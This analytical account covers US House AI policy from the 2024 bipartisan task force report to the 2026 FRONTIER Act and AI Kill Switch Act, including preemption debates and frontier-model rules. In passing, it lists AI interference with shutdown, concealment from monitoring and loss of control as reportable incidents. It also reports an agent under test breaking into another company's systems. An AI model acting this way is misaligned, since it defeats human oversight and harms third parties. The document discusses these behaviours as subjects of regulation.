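Twelve of the 15 chapters fit a committee's field fairly well, so a committee's staff can turn to the chapter on their subject and find recommendations that their committee has the power to act on. The other three, on preemption, content authenticity (how to tell real material from AI-generated material), and open and closed systems, span several committees' fields.

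The chapters of the task force's report follow the committee system as a whole more closely than they follow the interests of the 24 members. Small business got a chapter, although no member sat on the Small Business Committee. Two members sat on the Transportation Committee, but transportation got no chapter, even though self-driving cars were among the most visible uses of AI and Lieu had emphasized them in 2023.

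The report's main regulatory choice was sectoral regulation, which leaves AI rules to the agency that already oversees each field. The Food and Drug Administration would handle a program that reads X-rays, and banking regulators would handle one that scores loan applications. The advantage of this approach is that these agencies already know their industries and have legal powers. Its main weakness is that a general-purpose model does not belong to any one sector. The same chatbot can summarize a medical record and write computer code, and no existing agency had clear responsibility for the underlying model.

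That was much closer to Obernolte's position of 2023 than to Lieu's call for an AI agency. The panel's membership partly explains this. A new agency would have taken power from the agencies that existing committees oversee, and members from 17 of those committees had little reason to want that. But Republican opposition alone would probably have led to the same result, since Buck had opposed a single agency even while cosponsoring Lieu's bill.

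Business groups liked the task force's report. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) that the report closely matched the Chamber's call for a "sector-specific, risk-based approach". The Chamber also welcomed the report's attention to small businesses.

The members put off the decision on preemption. In their chapter on it, they described several forms, including floors and ceilings, and noted that each raised difficult legal questions, but recommended only a study of the federal and state rules that already applied to AI. This was cautious for December 2024, because states had started to act. Colorado had passed a law on high-risk AI systems in May. California's legislature had passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September.

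The disagreement did not follow party lines exactly. Eshoo and Bera were among eight California Democrats in the House who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047. But opposing one state bill is very different from stopping all states from writing their own, and an evenly divided panel could recommend a study without its members having to take a side.

### First step or missed chance

DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024) called the report "consensus-driven". A recommendation that both Burlison and Ocasio-Cortez could accept had some chance of surviving a change of majority. But consensus also made the report cautious. Many of its recommendations are for Congress to support, encourage or examine something, which commits nobody to a particular rule.

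Kudrin and colleagues write that the report fulfilled the purpose Obernolte had announced in February, to detail the regulatory standards and congressional actions needed. The report does detail dozens of actions, but it is less complete on standards. On healthcare, for example, the task force recommended that Congress support the development of liability standards for AI, but did not say whether the doctor, the hospital or the developer should pay when a program contributes to a wrong diagnosis. The panel included three physicians, who could have been expected to have views on that question.

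The report also lacks a chapter devoted mainly to elections or to catastrophic risks from the most capable models, although Lieu had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. As Insurance Journal noted, the task force acknowledged in general terms that it had not fully explored "many issues of significant relevance to AI".

The members answered that they had never meant the report to finish the job. Lieu called it "a foundation", and Beyer praised its "timely, productive, bipartisan recommendations" in a statement quoted in Graham's *House Task Force on AI releases 273-page report of policy recommendations*. In its own words, the report is "certainly not the final word on AI issues for Congress", and it is meant as a tool for evaluating proposals. The Computing Research Association, which represents computing researchers, largely accepted this in *Bipartisan House Task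 Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024). It thought the panel had said the right things about research, as a Senate report had in May, but it wanted further action from Congress.

It is a fair answer for a panel that could not pass bills, but it would have been more convincing if the report had ranked its 89 recommendations or said which committee should take up each one first. The 118th Congress ended 17 days after the report's release, so any recommendation that needed a new law had to wait for the next Congress, whose committee chairs had not sat on the panel or had only just taken over.

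## 2025 and 2026: what the leaders and members did next

Johnson and Jeffries did not renew the task force when the 119th Congress opened in January 2025. Republicans still held the House, and work on AI policy went back to the standing committees. Twenty-two of the task force's 24 members returned to Congress. Eshoo had retired, and Steel had lost her seat.

In December 2025 Democratic leaders set up the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. Lieu, Foushee and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey lead it, and the senior Democrats on the Energy and Commerce and Science committees also sit on it. Unlike the task force, the commission serves only one party. Lieu said in June 2026 that it would give Jeffries a framework by the end of the year "for when Democrats are in control next year", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

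Obernolte had no comparable position among Republicans. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told reporters that month that he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee and its chairman, Brett Guthrie, for AI legislation, rather than to Obernolte, who sits on the committee.

### One national rule or fifty

The task force had recommended only a study of preemption, but within five months, in May 2025, House Republicans passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Obernolte defended the ban, arguing that AI is interstate business and that a patchwork of state rules hurts small developers most because they cannot afford lawyers in every state. The argument has some force, but Congress had no federal rule ready to replace the state ones. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the ban.

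In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Lieu's office replied the next day that "only Congress can establish" a framework that preempts state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu also said that month federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard".

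So both men accepted preemption in principle, as Lieu had when he wrote his encryption bill. They disagreed about what Congress had to offer first, and later about how much freedom states should keep to set their own rules. In November 2026 Lieu asked the industry whether it would rather be regulated by Washington or every state separately. But he also said he would reject a federal ceiling on how strict state rules could be. With only a federal floor, companies could still face fifty sets of stricter rules, so he was offering them less than his question implied.

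### The June 2026 draft

Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill before persuading Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, according to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research group. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong cyber capabilities, had helped motivate her. On June 4, 2026, they released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for comment before formal introduction. Franklin, another task force member, joined them, along with Scott Peters, Suhas Subramanyam and Erin Houchin.

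The draft was 269 pages long. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its main safety rules, which would apply to developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each developer would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Private auditors, licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would check twice a year whether the developer was complying and had an adequate plan. Developers would have 15 days to report a safety incident and 24 hours to report an imminent risk. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

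In return, for three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people and businesses use AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* noted that California's laws on chatbots and deepfake pornography would have survived. The state could not have enforced its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data.

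Development and use are sometimes hard to separate. A state rule that bars chatbots from encouraging self-harm regulates a product in use, but a developer may have to change the model's training to comply. Courts would probably have had to decide whether such a rule regulated development or use.

The draft would also have displaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office preferred to say that the draft "federalized" them, although the text did not distinguish this from preemption. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the office argued that the draft would "elevate leading state-level" protections to nationwide standards. State attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce them.

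Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He said the draft would turn the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling. His group, which campaigns for AI safety, had already bought advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked that the draft addressed loss of control over AI, but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding the states.

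The critics and Trahan were partly describing different states. Most of the country had no frontier safety law and would have gained one. California, New York and Illinois would have lost the power to go further for three years, a long time in AI. The authority of CAISI, which would have licensed the auditors, would have expired on the same schedule, so CAISI could have disappeared just as states regained their powers.

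The Democratic commission rejected the draft the day it was released, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for talks. This put Lieu and Foushee publicly against Obernolte and Franklin, eighteen months after all four had backed the task force's report. Lieu softened the rejection a few days later. He said the commission spoke only for itself, and that he shared Trahan's sense of urgency but thought she had not built a consensus.

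NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the effort in general but objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" that might expose trade secrets. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23 the same six members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It kept the draft's rules for frontier models but left out its sections on education, the workforce and sharing information about cyber threats. It also replaced the single revenue test with three tiers (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it.

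| Tier | Who falls into it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a risk plan; hire an independent auditor each year; register with the Commerce Department |
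| Very large frontier developer | Over the past three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed organization to assess its risk controls at least every six months |

The annual auditor checks whether a company has followed its own plan, while the licensed organization has the much harder job of judging whether the plan is good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to measure either, and the test could allow a very useful model to be more dangerous.

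Franklin argued that tying the rules to development spending would cover "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and spare startups, as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This approach improves on the June draft, which would have missed a laboratory that spent billions but sold little. A laboratory with no sales would still be in the lowest tier, however much it spent. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which is a problem if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

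Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of the draft's 15 days. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, renewable on new findings. Fines for defying an order could reach $10 million per violation per day.

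The government had already improvised something similar. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users until the department lifted the controls later that month. LawAI argued that Congress should replace this approach because it relied on powers never designed for frontier AI and gave Anthropic no due process. The FRONTIER Act would at least give a company a hearing and a way to go to court.

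The sponsors gave up less on state law than the critics had wanted. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could still have rules on children, on the use of AI and on governments' own purchases. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions no expiry date, whereas the draft set one at three years. It also names existing California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, although the word "new" could suggest that the bill would affect only future laws.

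The sponsors presented the bill as the product of the criticism. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Peters said that he had backed the June draft "so we could develop a better bill" and that the process had worked. Subramanyam, less satisfied, called the bill "not perfect" but wanted something that could pass in the current Congress. By late August he was pressing for a September committee vote and for added language on containing AI systems, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

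Trahan moved further from broad preemption on November 19, after Democrats had won the House. Her new outline would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal standard, "to create a federal floor". She had not published bill text by the end of the month. The outline met the main Democratic objection but gave up most of what Obernolte had wanted from preemption, because California could again write stricter rules for the whole industry. Lieu was drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would also set a floor.

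### Lieu's kill switch bill

On the same day as the FRONTIER Act, Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful AI systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets two tests, and a company must meet both:

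- The computing used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices.
- The company offers the system to others and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

A system that cost $150 million to train, at cloud prices, and earned $400 million last year would pass the first test but fail the second, so its operator would have no duties under the bill. If an affiliate had earned another $100 million from the same system, the total would reach $500 million and the bill would apply. But if cloud computing became a third cheaper, the same training run would cost $100 million, which does not exceed the threshold, and the bill could stop applying.

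The revenue test has a larger gap. A model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so on a literal reading its operator would be exempt until January 2028, by which time many models have a successor. Homeland Security could fix this, because the bill requires the department to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and then every year. The FRONTIER Act would require any developer that used enough computing power to report incidents, whatever it earned.

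Lieu's bill would give the companies it covers 15 days to report a covered incident. These incidents include interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, from suspending some accounts to a full shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

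Ordinary violations could cost $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. Carson and Steinhauser, who had both opposed preemption in June, praised the bill, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

The reporting deadline is the bill's weak point. An emergency power is of limited use if the department can learn of the emergency two weeks late, and the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would work better. A shutdown order also works best on a system that runs on a company's own servers. A company that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) cannot recall the copies.

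Two days before the bill's introduction, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent it was testing had broken into another company's systems. The bill would probably not have covered that incident, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agent relied partly on an unreleased model. A lawyer could counter that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which this no longer was. But Homeland Security could not settle the point by updating the definition of an incident, because the bill does not give it that power.

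Lieu's text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so he did not write it in response. The FRONTIER Act fits the case better because it counts loss of control as a reportable incident, without a general exception for tests, and covers models a company uses only internally.

The two bills would also conflict if both became law. Under Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary's orders would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Lieu's bill would give Homeland Security a shutdown power. The Commerce power would apply while a risk is present or impending and the Homeland Security power after an incident has occurred, but an out-of-control model could easily meet both conditions. Congress would have to choose one department or say which order prevails.

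### After the November 2026 elections

House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on November 18, 2026, without opposition. Political Wire's *Ted Lieu Is Elected House Democratic Caucus Chair* (2026) describes the position as the party's fourth-ranking post. Lieu, who had been vice chair, takes over in January 2027, when the 120th Congress begins and Democrats take control of the House. He will be the first Asian American in the job. He will be among the leaders who decide what the majority takes up, though a caucus chair cannot send a bill to the floor alone.

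Obernolte will lose the chair of the Science subcommittee on research and technology, which he held in the 119th Congress, because the majority party chairs every committee and subcommittee. Any AI bill he sponsored in the next Congress would need a Democratic chair's cooperation. He therefore has a reason to settle with Trahan before January, while Democrats who want a stronger bill have a reason to wait.

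Neither bill had left committee by the end of November. The FRONTIER Act had been referred to the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action since. Lieu's bill was with the Homeland Security Committee. He told Bloomberg Government on November 9 that Congress could pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by the end of that session, though their sponsors could reintroduce them.

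Of the other task force members, French Hill gained the most formal power. He became chairman of the Financial Services Committee in January 2025, which put him in charge of the House's work on AI in banking. He too will lose his chair when Democrats take over. Franklin was an original cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act. Foushee, a junior member of the Science Committee in 2024, now helps write the Democrats' AI plans. The House's AI caucus lost one of its leaders when Eshoo retired.
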